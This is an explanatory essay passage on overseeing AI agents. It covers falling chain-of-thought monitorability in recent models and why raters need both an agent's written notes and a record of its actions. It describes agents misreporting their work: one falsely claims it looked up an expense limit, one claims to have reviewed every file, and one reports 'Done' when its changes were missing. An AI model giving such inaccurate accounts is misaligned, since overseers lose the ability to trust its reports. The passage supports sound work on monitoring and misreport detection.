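Developers have recently reported that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what their most capable models do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also do far more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it said the reasoning remained legible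 and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

These statements are mainly about automated monitors that look for harmful behaviour, and they come mostly from the developers' own tests. Davies and Bearman consider five indicators necessary, including how readable and how faithful the reasoning is, and found that none of the three companies reports all five.

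The faithfulness of an agent's explanation matters little for a single decision, as Fok and Weld argued, because the rater can check that €62.50 is over the €60 limit whatever led the agent to write it. But a rater who wants to know whether the agent will apply the limit next time needs to know what it did, and can't learn that from its words alone.

### When the narrator may be wrong

The redundancy effect is a poor reason to remove either the agent's words or the view of its actions. It applies to sources that match, but a rater can't assume that an agent's words match its actions and has to check whether they do.

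Suppose the expense agent falsely writes in its note that it looked up the daily limit. A rater who sees only the note has no evidence that this is false. A rater who sees only the recording could notice that the agent never opened the page with the limit, but would have to think of the limit unprompted. A rater who has both reads about the limit in the note and can see from the recording that the agent never looked it up.

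Raters may find the contradiction easier to catch than the omission, as readers of flawed moral reasoning did in the experiment by Park and colleagues. But those readers were comparing sentences in a short passage, while a rater would have to remember the note and watch a two-minute recording for something that never happens.

An overseer can check whether the claim is payable without either source. But when the agent says something about its own work, such as that it has reviewed every file, the overseer needs to see its actions, because a list of the defects it found doesn't show which files it never opened.

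Actions can mislead as well. *Claim Laundering* (2026) points out that a log may include an attempted action that had no effect. For example, the log would show an agent's click on a form's submit button even if the page had not responded. The agent that wrote "Done" really had passed 225 tests and sent its changes somewhere, but a developer had to check the result to find that the changes were missing from the place where they belonged.

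Comparing a report with a long log is slow, so software could do some of it first. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record, guided by the kinds of misreport they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in 409 reports, so a rater who checked only the flagged claims would miss about one in eight. Of the claims it flagged, 91% were false or unsupported. The same model caught 60% when they simply asked it to find such claims. The researchers used their own annotations as the correct answers, and no raters used the detector.
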